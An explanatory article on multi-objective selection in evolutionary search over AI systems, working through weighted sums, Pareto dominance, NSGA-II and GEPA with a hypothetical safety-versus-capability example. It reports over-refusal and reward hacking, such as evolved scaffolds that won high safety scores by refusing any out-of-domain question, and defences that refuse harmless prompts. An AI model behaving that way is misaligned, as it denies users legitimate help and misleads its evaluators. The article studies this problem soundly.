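# Multi-objective selection in the evolutionary training and evaluation of AI systems

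## Population-based search and the conflict between safety and capability

Multi-objective selection is the step in an evolutionary algorithm that decides which candidates survive when each has several scores. An evolutionary algorithm is a search method modeled loosely on natural selection. It keeps a group of candidate solutions, makes altered copies of them, scores the copies and lets the better ones replace the worse. Such methods date from the 1960s, and engineers have long used them for problems like factory scheduling and wing design. Researchers now also use them to build and test AI systems based on large language models. The scores for these systems usually include a measure of capability, such as the share of tasks a system completes, and a measure of safety, such as the share of attacks it resists. These goals can conflict, in which case no candidate is best on every score, and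 the kind of system the search produces depends on the rule for choosing survivors.

### The evolutionary loop

A run begins with a population, the current set of candidates. Variation produces new candidates from old ones, either by mutation, which changes a single parent, or by crossover, which combines two. Each new candidate is scored on a set of tests. Selection then determines which candidates stay or become parents, the survivors form the next generation, and the cycle repeats until the budget runs out. Many systems also keep an archive of good candidates, separate from the current population.

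Selection can act at two points in the cycle. In *Organon* (2026), a system that evolves computer programs for scientific problems, one procedure draws parents at random with odds that favour high scorers, and another trims the population, initially by keeping the highest-scoring programs that fit. Both procedures are easy to specify when each program has a single score, but when programs have several scores, someone has to define "highest-scoring".

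A candidate in AI work may be a set of numbers or a piece of text. *EvoPref* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) evolved low-rank adapters, which are small add-ons to a trained model. The original weight matrix W stays frozen, and the model computes with W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices. If W has d rows and k columns, and B and A share the narrow dimension r, the search adjusts (d + k) × r numbers rather than d × k, typically under 1 percent of the total. The population held 32 adapters for the language model Mistral-7B-Instruct. Mutation adds random noise to an adapter's numbers. Every ten generations, the amount of noise grows by a fifth if more than 20 percent of offspring improve on their parents, and shrinks by about 5 percent if fewer do. Crossover averages the parents' B matrices and A matrices separately, because an average of the products BA could have a rank above r and would no longer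 fit an adapter of that size.

Each adapter then gets three scores. A reward model (a model trained to predict which answers people prefer) scores helpfulness, the classifier Llama Guard 3 scores harmlessness, and 100 fixed questions from the TruthfulQA benchmark measure honesty. All adapters in a generation receive the same sample of 256 prompts, so that none survives selection just because its prompts were easier.

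Random noise is no use on text, so a language model usually makes the changes when the candidate is a prompt, a skill file (written instructions that an agent loads for a type of job) or an agent scaffold. A scaffold, sometimes called a harness, is the program around a language model that determines what calls go to the model and what happens to its answers. Rosser and Foerster (2025), in *AgentBreeder*, evolved scaffolds written in Python. They started with seven hand-designed scaffolds and had Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet write ten more in each of 20 generations, giving it either one parent with a short instruction for changing it or two parents to combine. *EvoSafeHarness* (2026) describes a similar loop for defensive harnesses, in which the component that proposes a new harness also reads an archive of earlier ones, with their scores and records of where they failed.

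Neural networks are ordinarily trained with a gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would improve the score. A Python scaffold has no weights to adjust this way. Jiang, Cai and colleagues (2026) add in *MOAE* that agent scores are often non-differentiable and appear only after a complete run. Evolutionary search needs only the score. Guo and colleagues used it for a different reason, since adapters can be trained with gradients. They argue that a gradient run settles into one narrow style of behaviour, whereas a population can hold several.

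Population-based search requires many evaluations. Jiang and colleagues evolve an agent's working instructions afresh for each query, which takes seven full runs where the plain agent needs one. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, this raised token use from about 59,000 to 451,000. Because the search takes so much computation, populations stay small, and it matters a good deal which candidates they include.

### Why safety and capability pull apart

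Attackers use jailbreaks to disguise harmful requests as ones a model will answer. Making the model's refusal criteria stricter blocks more jailbreaks, but also causes over-refusal, where the model declines innocent requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a stuck computer process. According to *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026), superficial cues such as safety-related keywords often trigger over-refusal.

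An experiment in *Understanding and Mitigating Overrefusal in LLMs* (2025) fits the picture of a line. It compared benign prompts near the models' safety boundary with a general pool from *OR-Bench* (2024), a benchmark with 80,000 prompts for measuring over-refusal and 600 toxic prompts for checking that models still refuse harmful requests. In every model family, the average refusal rate was markedly higher for the prompts near the boundary.

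Ordinary capability tests can miss this damage. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) compared two defences, Self-Reminder and RPO, on science questions, mathematics and programming. Both refused under 1 percent of these prompts on average. On XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble unsafe ones, the undefended model refused 12.22 percent, and the two defences refused 8.34 and 16.11 percentage points more. A search that scored only task success and attack resistance would have found almost no drawback to either defence. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) measures helpfulness on such harmless prompts, and a search should treat this as a separate objective.

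Selection rewards whatever raises the score, including useless refusals. In one run, Rosser and Foerster paired safety with GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. The scaffold with the best safety score reached 95.2 on safety but only 49.6 on helpfulness, compared with 29.2 and 86.8 for a plain agent that reasons step by step. Some scaffolds gained their safety points by replying "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" to any question outside their domain. Rosser and Foerster class this as reward hacking, meaning a high score without the behaviour the score is meant to measure. In their run on DROP, a reading-comprehension test, the safest scaffold scored 86.0 on safety and still had 83.6 on helpfulness, but only 62.0 on the reading test, against 79.0 for the most capable scaffold of the same run.

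Jiang and colleagues found a similar trade-off in travel planning. With the model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, choosing the safest candidate for each query cut the average risk score from 0.275 to 0.022 but lowered the task score from 0.631 to 0.538. A more balanced choice from the same candidates improved on the original agent in both respects, with a risk score of 0.179 and a task score of 0.726. *TERM* (2026) likewise reports a defence that, on three models, had the highest attack resistance and the lowest over-refusal of all those compared. So a mediocre system can often improve in both safety and capability, and the two start to conflict once the easy gains are gone. How closely safety and helpfulness correlate in a given population has to be measured.

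Some designers build safeguards into the search. For example, the first stage of *Evolution Under Fire* (2026), which evolves agent harnesses, rejects apparent safety gains that come from failing tasks. Evidence on the wider question of how self-evolution affects safety is limited. *Harmony Harness* (2026) observes that agent-safety benchmarks test static agents and rarely study this effect.

### Six configurations and three places

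A hypothetical search has produced six agent configurations, and only three may survive. Each has a score from 0 to 100 on three objectives, where higher is better.

| Configuration | Task success | Attacks resisted | Benign requests answered | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 92 | 242 |
| B | 84 | 80 | 88 | 252 |
| C | 78 | 90 | 80 | 248 |
| D | 60 | 99 | 50 | 209 |
| E | 82 | 78 | 85 | 245 |
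| F | 85 | 62 | 95 | 242 |

A configuration's three scores form its objective vector. Objectives conflict when no candidate has the best value on all of them. These objectives conflict because A scores highest on task success, D on attacks resisted and F on benign requests. D has a similar profile to the scaffold that reached a safety score of 95.2 by refusing requests.

Pareto dominance compares two score vectors without weighing one objective against another. If uⱼ(X) is the score of X on objective j, then X dominates Y when uⱼ(X) ≥ uⱼ(Y) for every j and uⱼ(X) > uⱼ(Y) for at least one j. In the table, B dominates E, scoring 84 against 82, 80 against 78 and 88 against 85. In every other pair, neither dominates the other. For example, C resists more attacks than B but completes fewer tasks.

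The non-dominated front is the set of candidates that no other candidate dominates, here A, B, C, D and F. *A tutorial on multiobjective optimization* (Emmerich and Deutz, 2018) states that any finite, non-empty set has such a front. The tutorial assumes that objectives are minimised, so its inequalities run the other way. The front depends on which candidates are compared, so a seventh configuration could dominate several of these five. Jiang and colleagues caution that their small archive does not approximate the best attainable front.

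A decision maker, the person or body whose preferences determine which trade-offs are acceptable, must still choose which system on the front to deploy. Moving from B to C lowers task success by 6 points and benign requests answered by 8, but raises attack resistance by 10. A hospital might accept that trade-off while a software firm might reject it, and either choice would be consistent with the scores.

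### The weighted sum and its limits

A simple way to rank the six configurations is by a weighted sum of their scores. The last column shows the totals with equal weights, which select B, C and E to survive. E takes the third place although B beats it on every objective. Judged by its scores, E adds nothing to the next generation that B does not, while the three configurations that lead on some objective are all eliminated. B, C and E still survive if each objective is rescaled so that the worst value in the table becomes 0 and the best becomes 1, so the result is not due to the scale of the scores.

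Emmerich and Deutz prove that the candidate with the best weighted sum is never dominated, provided all weights are above zero. A candidate that dominated it would score at least as high on every objective and higher on one, and so would have a larger total. But the proof applies only to the top candidate. A population needs several survivors, and a slightly inferior near-copy of the top candidate can easily outscore a candidate with a different strength.

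Weights also fix an exchange rate between objectives before anyone has seen the candidates. With equal weights, one point of attack resistance is worth one point of task success, whether resistance rises from 60 to 61 or from 98 to 99, and whether the system answers nine benign requests in ten or only half of them. If the decision maker wants more safety and doubles the weight on attacks resisted, the leading totals become 338 for C, 332 for B and 323 for E, so the same three survive in a new order. At triple weight, the leading totals become 428 for C, 412 for B and 407 for D, so D, which refuses half of all benign requests, replaces E. The switch happens at a weight of about 2.7, which would be hard to know without first looking at the candidates.

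A weighted sum cannot select some non-dominated candidates, whatever the weights. If we leave out benign requests and compare only task success and attacks resisted, F, at (85, 62), is still non-dominated. With weight w on task success and 1 − w on attacks resisted, F beats A only if w is below 2/7, about 0.29, because it gives up 5 points of task success for 2 of resistance. It beats B only if w is above 18/19, about 0.95, because it gains 1 point of task success and loses 18 of resistance. No value of w meets both conditions. On a plot of the two scores, F lies below the straight line from A to B. Emmerich and Deutz call such a stretch of the front concave, and they show that where a front is concave throughout, a weighted sum tends to return only the extremes, each of them best on a single objective. Changing the weights then does not help a decision maker find a compromise in the middle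 of the front.

Other formulas can select candidates that lie in a dent. The weighted Chebyshev distance ranks a candidate by its largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. With the best scores in the table, (90, 99), as the ideal and weights of 7 on task success and 1 on resistance, F comes first with a distance of 37, ahead of A with 39 and B with 42. Someone still has to choose the weights.

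Decision makers can state their preferences before the search, after seeing the trade-offs it has found, or repeatedly while it runs. Those who know how much of one objective they would give up for another, and will not change their minds, lose little by stating this at the start. Jiang and colleagues' method keeps non-dominated candidates during the search and applies the preference only at deployment, so a change of preference does not require another search. The method beat one equal-weight sum in their tests, though they acknowledge that this does not prove it better than every choice of weights. Waiting also requires room to keep the non-dominated candidates. Five of the six configurations above are non-dominated, but there are only three places.

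## Selection by Pareto dominance

NSGA-II (non-dominated sorting genetic algorithm, version II) is the most widely used multi-objective evolutionary algorithm, according to *Illustrating the Efficiency of Popular Evolutionary Multi-Objective Algorithms Using Runtime Analysis* (Dang, Opris and Sudholt, 2024). It ranks candidates by Pareto dominance, without using weights, and breaks ties in favour of those whose scores lie far from their neighbours'.

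Deb, Pratap and colleagues (2002), in *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm*, designed NSGA-II to fix three faults of the original NSGA. The original was slow, could lose good candidates from one generation to the next, and required users to set a distance within which two candidates counted as neighbours.

### One generation of NSGA-II

In each generation, NSGA-II merges N parents and N offspring into one pool of 2N and keeps N of them. A good parent can therefore survive until better candidates replace it, a property called elitism. In the running example, N is 3, and the six configurations are three parents and three offspring.

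Non-dominated sorting then divides the pool into fronts. The first front contains the candidates that no other candidate dominates. The second contains those that are non-dominated once the first front is removed, and so on until the pool is empty. Whole fronts enter the new population in order until one is too large for the remaining places. NSGA-II ranks the members of that front by crowding distance, a measure of how far each lies from its neighbours, and admits the most isolated ones.

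The algorithm then chooses parents from the survivors by binary tournament. It draws two at random and picks the one from the better front, or the one with the larger crowding distance if both come from the same front.

For each candidate, the sorting step counts how many others dominate it and lists those it dominates. Candidates with a count of zero form the first front. The algorithm then goes through their lists, lowering a candidate's count by one each time it appears, and any candidate whose count reaches zero joins the second front. In the example, B's list contains E and the other lists are empty. E's count starts at one and drops to zero when the algorithm goes through B's list, so E alone forms the second front.

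With M objectives and N candidates, the number of comparisons grows as MN². The original NSGA needed on the order of MN³, as *Merge Non-Dominated Sorting Algorithm for Many-Objective Optimization* (2018) notes, because it repeated all the pairwise comparisons for every front. *Hybridizing Non-dominated Sorting Algorithms* (2017) builds on a method whose running time grows as N(log N)^(M−1), which is faster when there are few objectives or many candidates.

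Sorting speed hardly matters for AI systems. Sorting 200 candidates on three objectives needs roughly 120,000 comparisons, which take well under a second, whereas testing a single agent can take minutes and cost dollars. *SkillMOO* (Gong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used NSGA-II to evolve bundles of skill files for a coding agent, with pass rate and inference cost as the objectives. Evaluating one candidate cost between $0.10 and $14, so the study kept a population of four and ran three generations. Deb and colleagues had tested NSGA-II on mathematical functions, with a population of 100 and 25,000 evaluations per run. It spread its candidates along the front more evenly than two rival algorithms on all nine test problems, but each problem had only two objectives. Those results are weak evidence of how well NSGA-II works with a population of three or four.

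### Crowding distance on the six configurations

To compute crowding distance, NSGA-II sorts the members of a front by one objective at a time. For a candidate X, let uⱼ⁺ be the next higher score on objective j and uⱼ⁻ the next lower one. The crowding distance is

d(X) = Σⱼ (uⱼ⁺ − uⱼ⁻) / (uⱼᵐᵃˣ − uⱼᵐⁱⁿ),

where the maximum and minimum are those of the front. A candidate with the highest or lowest score on any objective has a neighbour on one side only, and it receives an infinite distance.

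The first front has five members (A, B, C, D and F), but only three places are available. The members' scores span 30 points on task success, 39 on attacks resisted and 45 on benign requests answered.

| Configuration | Task success | Attacks resisted | Benign requests answered | Crowding distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | highest | lowest | (95 − 88)/45 = 0.16 | ∞ |
| B | (85 − 78)/30 = 0.23 | (90 − 62)/39 = 0.72 | (92 − 80)/45 = 0.27 | 1.22 |
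| C | (84 − 60)/30 = 0.80 | (99 − 80)/39 = 0.49 | (88 − 50)/45 = 0.84 | 2.13 |
| D | lowest | highest | lowest | ∞ |
| F | (90 − 84)/30 = 0.20 | (80 − 60)/39 = 0.51 | highest | ∞ |

NSGA-II therefore keeps A, D and F and drops both balanced candidates. The equal-weight sum kept B, C and E, so the two rules disagree on all six candidates. Since all three survivors have infinite crowding distance, tournaments between them are decided at random, and D, which refuses half of all benign requests, is as likely to become a parent as A or F.

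This result is largely due to the small population. C would survive if there were a fourth place, and B would too if there were a fifth. Solutions at either end of an objective have infinite distance, so M objectives can fill up to 2M places before finite distances affect selection. Three objectives can therefore fill six places, which would be a modest share of the 32 adapters in *EvoPref* but is twice the size of the population here.

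C ranks above B mainly because D scores far below the rest of the front on task success and benign requests. Those gaps account for more than half of C's crowding distance, which would be smaller if D scored higher.

The candidate with the lowest score on an objective receives an infinite crowding distance, as does the one with the highest. With two objectives this makes no difference, since the candidate lowest on one is highest on the other. With three, it can protect a candidate that is not the best on any objective. A configuration scoring 88 on task success, 58 on attacks resisted and 94 on benign requests would be non-dominated among the six, and it would have an infinite crowding distance solely because it resisted the fewest attacks.

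Crowding distance can also discard candidates worth keeping. Zheng and Doerr (2021), in *Mathematical Runtime Analysis for the Non-Dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm II (NSGA-II)*, studied OneMinMax, a problem that scores a string of bits on its number of zeros and its number of ones. Every string is an optimal trade-off, so the algorithm only has to find and keep one string for each possible number of ones. They proved that NSGA-II never loses a point of the front if the population is at least four times as large as the front. In their experiments with a population the same size as the front, the population missed about 20 percent of the front, and about 40 percent on a second problem. The population still kept both extremes and covered the rest evenly, which may be good enough for a decision maker who wants a representative selection.

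Part of the problem is that NSGA-II computes the crowding distances once and then uses them to remove several candidates. If the search had produced a near-copy of B, the two would make each other look crowded, and NSGA-II might drop both, even though dropping one would have left the other with plenty of room. *Approximation Guarantees for the Non-Dominated Sorting Genetic Algorithm II (NSGA-II)* (2022) shows that recomputing the distances after every removal leads to a much more even population. Recomputing would not keep C in the population here, because removing B raises C's distance only from 2.13 to 2.72, while the other three candidates' distances are still infinite. Later algorithms such as NSGA-III, MOEA/D and SMS-EMOA use other methods to spread the population.

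### What dominance guarantees

Anyone who wants higher scores on every objective can discard E in favour of B without first deciding how many points of task success would offset a point of safety.

The guarantee covers only the listed objectives. If E used half as many tokens as B and token use were a fourth objective, B would no longer dominate E.

Discarding every dominated candidate can also slow the search. Dang and colleagues constructed a problem with two optimal solutions that both dominate all the others. The simple algorithm GSEMO deletes all dominated candidates, so its population shrinks to a single member as soon as it finds one optimum. It must then reach the other by flipping all n bits at once, which takes at least nⁿ evaluations on average, or about 10²⁶ for 20 bits. NSGA-II keeps dominated candidates in its later fronts when the population has room, so it can improve them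 step by step. With duplicates removed and a population of at least four, it needs on the order of n log n evaluations. The problem is artificial, but it gives a reason to keep a configuration like E as a parent even though nobody would deploy it.

Dominance also depends only on the order of the scores. Squaring every task score, or reporting attack resistance on a logarithmic scale, does not change any of the fronts. One algorithm in *Rank-based Non-dominated Sorting* (2022) uses this to establish dominance from ranks alone. Designers can therefore combine a percentage, a reward-model score and a cost in dollars without converting them to a common unit.

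Crowding distance is more sensitive to rescaling than dominance is. Shifting or stretching a scale has no effect on it, because the formula divides by the range, but a nonlinear rescaling can change it. Replacing the scores on the first front with ranks from 1 to 5 leaves the front unchanged but gives B and C the same distance, 1.5. The fourth place, which went to C on the original scores, would then be decided at random between them. So the scale on which designers report a safety score can affect which compromise survives, even in an algorithm without weights.

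### What dominance leaves open

Pareto dominance does not rank solutions on the same front, so NSGA-II chooses between them by crowding distance, which measures how unusual a solution's trade-off is rather than how good it is. NSGA-II has no setting that lets a decision maker favor one trade-off over another.

Deb and colleagues intended the algorithm to find a wide range of trade-offs so that the user could choose one after the run. This works when the population is large enough to include the trade-off the user wants.

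Pareto dominance also sets no minimum for safety or usefulness. Suppose the pool contained, in place of E, a configuration that refuses every request. It would score 0 on task success, 100 on attacks resisted and 0 on benign requests. No other configuration would dominate it, since D resists only 99 percent of attacks. It would also replace D at all of D's extreme positions, leaving D with a finite crowding distance. NSGA-II would then keep A, F and the configuration that refuses everything. For the same reason, it would keep a configuration that resists no attacks if that configuration completed slightly more tasks than all the others.

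Pareto dominance does not set a minimum score on any objective, so a minimum has to be added separately. Deb and colleagues offer one way to do this, which is to redefine dominance so that any candidate that meets a constraint dominates any candidate that violates it, though someone must still choose the constraint.

### Pareto selection across examples in GEPA

GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, is a method for improving the prompts of an AI system (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025). To build its Pareto front, it usually treats each validation example as a separate objective, even though all the examples may measure the same thing, such as whether an answer is correct.

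In each round, GEPA picks a parent prompt and runs it on a few training examples. A language model reads the record of the run and writes a revised prompt. If the revision does better than its parent on the same examples, GEPA scores it on the whole validation set and adds it to the pool.

To choose the parent, GEPA finds the candidates with the best score on each validation example. It then prunes dominated candidates and samples from the rest, with probability proportional to the number of examples on which each has the best score. Suppose prompt P solves examples 1, 2 and 3, Q solves 1 and 2, and R solves only 4. Q ties with P on examples 1 and 2, but P also solves 3 and therefore dominates Q, so GEPA prunes Q. P has the best score on three examples and R on one, so GEPA picks P with probability 3/4 and R with probability 1/4. A method that always revised the prompt with the best average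 would never use R, even though only R solves example 4.

Agrawal and colleagues tested this on four benchmarks with the model Qwen3-8B, changing only how the search chose parents. GEPA's rule raised the average score by 12.44 points over the starting prompts, compared with 6.05 for always revising the best candidate and 5.11 for beam search, which keeps the top four. On IFBench, a test of following instructions, always revising the best candidate produced a prompt that scored 30.44, below the starting prompt's 36.90. The experiment is good evidence that diversity among parents helps a search for one goal, but it does not test a conflict between two goals.

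Google Cloud's *Multi-objective optimization*, part of the documentation for the program-evolving system AlphaEvolve, warns that supplying a separate score for each of five benchmarks can lead to overfitting on some of them. It says a single total carried over better to unseen benchmarks, but gives no figures, so it is weaker evidence than the GEPA comparison, which used held-out test questions. Still, separate scores do not always help. In *optimize_anything*, Agrawal, Lee and colleagues (2026) extended GEPA to code and other text, and found that a front shared across related tasks improved programs for graphics processors. On circle-packing problems that had little in common, sharing lowered the score from 2.6360 to 2.5973 when the search covered eleven problems at once.

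Their extension also allows the front to compare whole metrics, such as accuracy and cost, instead of single examples. It still rewards only the best candidate on each metric, which is a narrower rule than Pareto dominance. GEPA's user guide *Candidate Selection Strategies* gives the example of a candidate that scores 0.80 for accuracy and 0.70 for speed. One rival scores 0.95 and 0.30, and the other scores 0.50 and 0.90. Neither rival dominates the candidate, but it never becomes a parent because it is best on neither metric. For searches with few objectives, the guide recommends a custom selector that draws from all non-dominated candidates.

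With one front entry per objective, GEPA would choose its parents from A, D and F, the same three that NSGA-II keeps. More places would not help B or C, because neither leads on any objective. Using one entry per example instead gives balanced candidates more chances to lead, and can make E eligible again. B completes 84 percent of tasks and E completes 82 percent, but E may solve some of the 16 percent that B fails, which a front built from averages cannot show.

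Not being chosen as a parent matters less in GEPA than in NSGA-II. *AdaGEPA* (2026) explains that pruning affects only the choice of parents and removes nothing from the pool. At the end, GEPA returns the candidate with the best average validation score. If that score were the plain average of the three objectives in the example, GEPA would return B, even though it had never used B as a parent.

The last step is therefore a weighted sum, and whoever assembles the validation set determines the weights, perhaps without meaning to. If the set held 80 ordinary tasks and 20 attacks, each scored as pass or fail, one percentage point of task success would count four times as much as one percentage point of attack resistance.

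## Why most candidates become non-dominated

Pareto dominance eliminated only one of the six configurations in the running example, so the choice among the other five depended on crowding distance. This is common because the share of candidates on the first front rises quickly with the number of objectives, and conflict between the objectives raises it further.

### How large a front to expect

Suppose candidates have random scores, with independent objectives and no ties. Candidate X then beats candidate Y on any one objective with probability 1/2, and on all m objectives with probability 1/2^m. Y is just as likely to dominate X, so one dominates the other with probability 1/2^(m−1), as Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues (2021) point out in *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* This probability is 1/2 with two objectives, 1/4 with three and 1/512 with ten.

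The same fraction matters for mutation. *Improving Many-Objective Evolutionary Algorithms by Means of Edge-Rotated Cones* (Wang, Deutz and colleagues, 2020) considers a small ball around a candidate's score vector. With m objectives, the share of the ball that dominates the candidate shrinks in proportion to 1/2^(m−1). If a mutation is equally likely to raise or lower each score, the child dominates its parent one time in eight with three objectives and one time in 1,024 with ten.

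Let E(n, m) be the average number of non-dominated candidates in a population of n random candidates scored on m objectives. Let L be the candidate with the lowest score on the last objective.

- L cannot dominate any other candidate, so removing it does not change which of the others are non-dominated. On average there are E(n−1, m) of these.
- Every other candidate beats L on the last objective. L is therefore non-dominated only if no candidate dominates it on the remaining m−1 objectives. On those objectives L is an ordinary random member of the population, so the chance is E(n, m−1)/n.

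Adding the two gives

E(n, m) = E(n−1, m) + E(n, m−1)/n,

with E(n, 1) = 1, because a single objective has one best candidate, and E(1, m) = 1, because a lone candidate has no rivals. For two objectives, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n, or about 5.2 for 100 candidates.

| Candidates | 2 objectives | 3 objectives | 4 objectives | 5 objectives | 10 objectives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.5 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 5.3 | 6.0 |
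| 10 | 2.9 | 5.1 | 6.9 | 8.1 | 9.9 |
| 100 | 5 | 14 | 28 | 44 | 94 |

*On the average number of maxima in a set of vectors* (Bentley, Kung and colleagues, 1978) gives the original counting result for non-dominated vectors, which it calls "maxima". For a fixed number of objectives m, the average number of non-dominated vectors in a population of n grows only about as fast as (ln n)^(m−1), so the front takes up a smaller share of a larger population. With three independent objectives, doubling the population from 100 to 200 raises the expected size of the front only from 14 to 18. Searches over AI systems use small populations, so a larger share of their candidates is non-dominated. With three independent objectives, the expected share is 14 percent for 100 candidates but 62 percent for six.

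Allmendinger and colleagues measured the same effect on NK-landscapes, artificial problems that score a string of bits by summing random contributions from each bit. In random populations of ten, about 30 percent of the strings were non-dominated with two objectives, 50 percent with three, over 70 percent with four and over 90 percent with six. The recurrence gives 29, 51, 69 and 89 percent for these cases. With 12 or more objectives, the share stayed above 90 percent at every population size they tried.

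These figures describe random candidates, but a search's population soon stops being random. Selection removes dominated candidates, so the survivors increasingly do not dominate each other. *Runtime Analysis for the NSGA-II* (Zheng and Doerr, 2022) recounts experiments by Purshouse and Fleming in which the non-dominated share of the population rose rapidly to 100 percent, while few new candidates dominated any current ones.

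### Conflict and correlation

If two objectives are exactly opposed, any candidate that is better on one is worse on the other. No candidate can then dominate another, so the front contains the whole population, and adding objectives cannot change this. This could happen with a set of agents that differ only in how strict their refusal rule is.

The six configurations rank in nearly opposite orders on the two objectives. From best to worst, the order is A, F, B, E, C, D on task success and D, C, B, E, F, A on attacks resisted. One order would be the exact reverse of the other, except that B comes before E in both. B therefore dominates E, which is the only case of dominance in the example. These two objectives alone put five of the six configurations on the front, where independent scores would put two or three.

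Objectives that rise and fall together instead make fewer candidates non-dominated. If they rank all candidates identically, the best candidate dominates every other and the front has one member. The six configurations rank in the same order on task success and on benign requests answered, except that A and F swap places. If a search used just these two objectives, the front would contain only A and F.

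*Impacts of Single-objective Landscapes on Multi-objective Optimization* (2026) also reports, from measurements on test problems, that the number of Pareto-optimal solutions falls as the correlation between objectives rises. The independent case in the table therefore falls between positively and negatively correlated objectives. A search that scores both attack resistance and willingness to answer should produce a larger front than the independent case, because these objectives tend to conflict.

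### Selection once dominance stops ranking

Suppose NSGA-II has a population of 50, so each generation it selects 50 candidates from a pool of 100 parents and offspring. With two independent objectives, about five candidates are on the first front. The algorithm admits several whole fronts, and crowding distance decides only the last few places. With ten independent objectives, about 94 candidates are on the first front. Dominance rules out only the other six, and crowding distance eliminates 44 more.

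Corne and Knowles (2009), in *Techniques for Highly Multiobjective Optimisation*, consider the large share of non-dominated candidates a main reason why popular algorithms scale poorly to five or more objectives. According to Li, Yang and Liu in *Shift-Based Density Estimation for Pareto-Based Algorithms in Many-Objective Optimization*, once crowding distance determines most of the selection, the final population usually spreads widely over the objective space but remains far from the best attainable front.

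Some of the survivors are very poor candidates called dominance-resistant solutions. They score well on some objectives and terribly on others, and the good scores make them hard to dominate. The term goes back at least to *Failure of Pareto-Based MOEAS* (Ikeda, Kita and Kobayashi, 2001). *Weak Pareto Boundary* (Zheng, Deng and Wang, 2025) measures a solution's resistance as one divided by the probability that a random candidate dominates it.

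This measure is easy to apply to the running example if every combination of scores from 0 to 100 is equally likely. To dominate B, a candidate must score at least 84, 80 and 88, which has a probability of 0.16 × 0.20 × 0.12, or about 1 in 260. To dominate D, it must score at least 60, 99 and 50, which has a probability of 0.40 × 0.01 × 0.50, or 1 in 500. D is the hardest of the six to dominate, although it comes last on two of the three objectives. The probability of dominating a configuration that refuses every request is zero.

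A candidate becomes much harder to dominate when it is near the limit on several objectives at once. Zheng and colleagues show that if a candidate is within a small distance ε of the limit on ν objectives, the chance of dominating it shrinks in proportion to ε^ν. Halving ε therefore halves the chance when ν is 1, but divides it by 16 when ν is 4.

They also counted how often such candidates appear in MultiGPO, one of the algorithms they tested, which uses a relaxed form of dominance that is supposed to eliminate them. They ran it 30 times on each of three test problems, recorded the population at every generation, and counted the members that were close to the limit on all objectives but one and could still improve on that one without worsening the others. They found between 204,000 and 374,000 with three objectives, and between 3.4 and 4.2 million with five. These counts equal roughly 14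 to 25 percent of the number of candidates evaluated with three objectives, and 62 to 77 percent with five. The test problems were designed to produce many such candidates, so these percentages are closer to a worst case than to what an ordinary search would produce.

Large fronts also make the decision maker's job harder. Choosing a trade-off after the run is reasonable with five candidates, but much less so with 94 candidates and ten objectives for each. Allmendinger and colleagues note that scatter plots lose information about dominance beyond three objectives, and that plotting ten objectives two at a time takes 45 plots.

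### Why NSGA-II fails from three objectives on

Zheng and Doerr proved that NSGA-II has another weakness, which does not depend on finding good candidates. They used versions of OneMinMax, which scores a string of bits on its number of zeros and its number of ones. The four-objective version counts the zeros and the ones separately in each half of the string. The three-objective version counts the zeros in the whole string, the ones in the first half and the ones in the second half. In both versions, as with two objectives, every string is an optimal trade-off. For strings of 40 bits, both fronts have 21 × 21 = 441 points.

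The theorem holds for any fixed number of objectives from four upward for which the problem is defined, and a companion theorem covers three. It applies to populations of any constant multiple of the front's size and to any kind of mutation or crossover. With very high probability, the population misses a constant fraction of the front for a number of generations exponential in the front's size. Recomputing crowding distances after each removal does not help. With two objectives, by contrast, a population four times the size of the front never loses a point on the front.

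The proof relies on tied scores. When NSGA-II sorts the pool by one objective, strings with equal scores are adjacent. Only the first and last string in each tied group have a neighbour with a different score, so that objective adds nothing to the crowding distance of the others. With four objectives and 21 possible scores each, at most 4 × 21 × 2 = 168 strings have a crowding distance above zero. If the population is 1,764, four times the size of the front, the pool has 3,528 strings, and at least 3,360 have a distance of zero. NSGA-II must discard 1,764 of these at random. A point on the front that depends on one such string has at least an even chance of being lost in that generation.

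Zheng and Doerr trace the difficulty to the way crowding distance handles each objective separately. With two objectives, sorting a front by one objective gives the reverse of sorting it by the other, so a candidate has the same two neighbours both times. With three or more, its neighbours can be different candidates on each objective, and they can be far away overall. They give an example with five candidates and four objectives:

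| Candidate | Objective 1 | Objective 2 | Objective 3 | Objective 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 99 | 101 | 0 | 200 |
| Q | 101 | 99 | 0 | 200 |
| R | 0 | 200 | 99 | 101 |
| S | 0 | 200 | 101 | 99 |
| T | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

P and Q are nearly identical, as are R and S, while T is far from all of them. But on every objective, T's score of 100 lies between a 99 and a 101. Its crowding distance is therefore 4 × 2/101, or about 0.08, whereas each of the others gets at least 0.98 from every objective. NSGA-II would drop T first and keep both pairs of near-duplicates. In the running example, B has a milder form of this problem. Its nearest neighbours on the front are F and C on task success and attacks resisted, but A and C on benign requests answered.

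Experiments with 40-bit strings matched the proof. On the four-objective problem, NSGA-II's coverage of the front rose at first and then stalled. Raising the population from 4 to 256 times the size of the front improved coverage only slightly. On the three-objective problem, with a population of 7,056, parents and offspring together covered an average of 291 of the 441 points after 1,000 generations. GSEMO, which has no fixed population size, covered the whole four-objective front after about 88,000 evaluations on average, while NSGA-II had not covered it after 1.76 million.

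Random discarding of this kind should not affect most searches over AI systems, because their populations are too small. If each of three objectives is a percentage from a test with 100 questions, there are 101 possible scores per objective, and as many as 606 candidates can have a positive crowding distance, far more than a population of 32. But the problem with T can arise with only five candidates, and Zheng and Doerr point out that it can also arise with continuous scores.

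The proof also isn't evidence against multi-objective selection in general. NSGA-III replaces crowding distance with a set of evenly spread directions. Opris, Dang and colleagues (2024) proved in *Runtime Analyses of NSGA-III on Many-Objective Problems* that, with a large enough population and enough directions, it takes on the order of n log n generations to cover the front of the version with an even number of objectives.

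### Using fewer objectives

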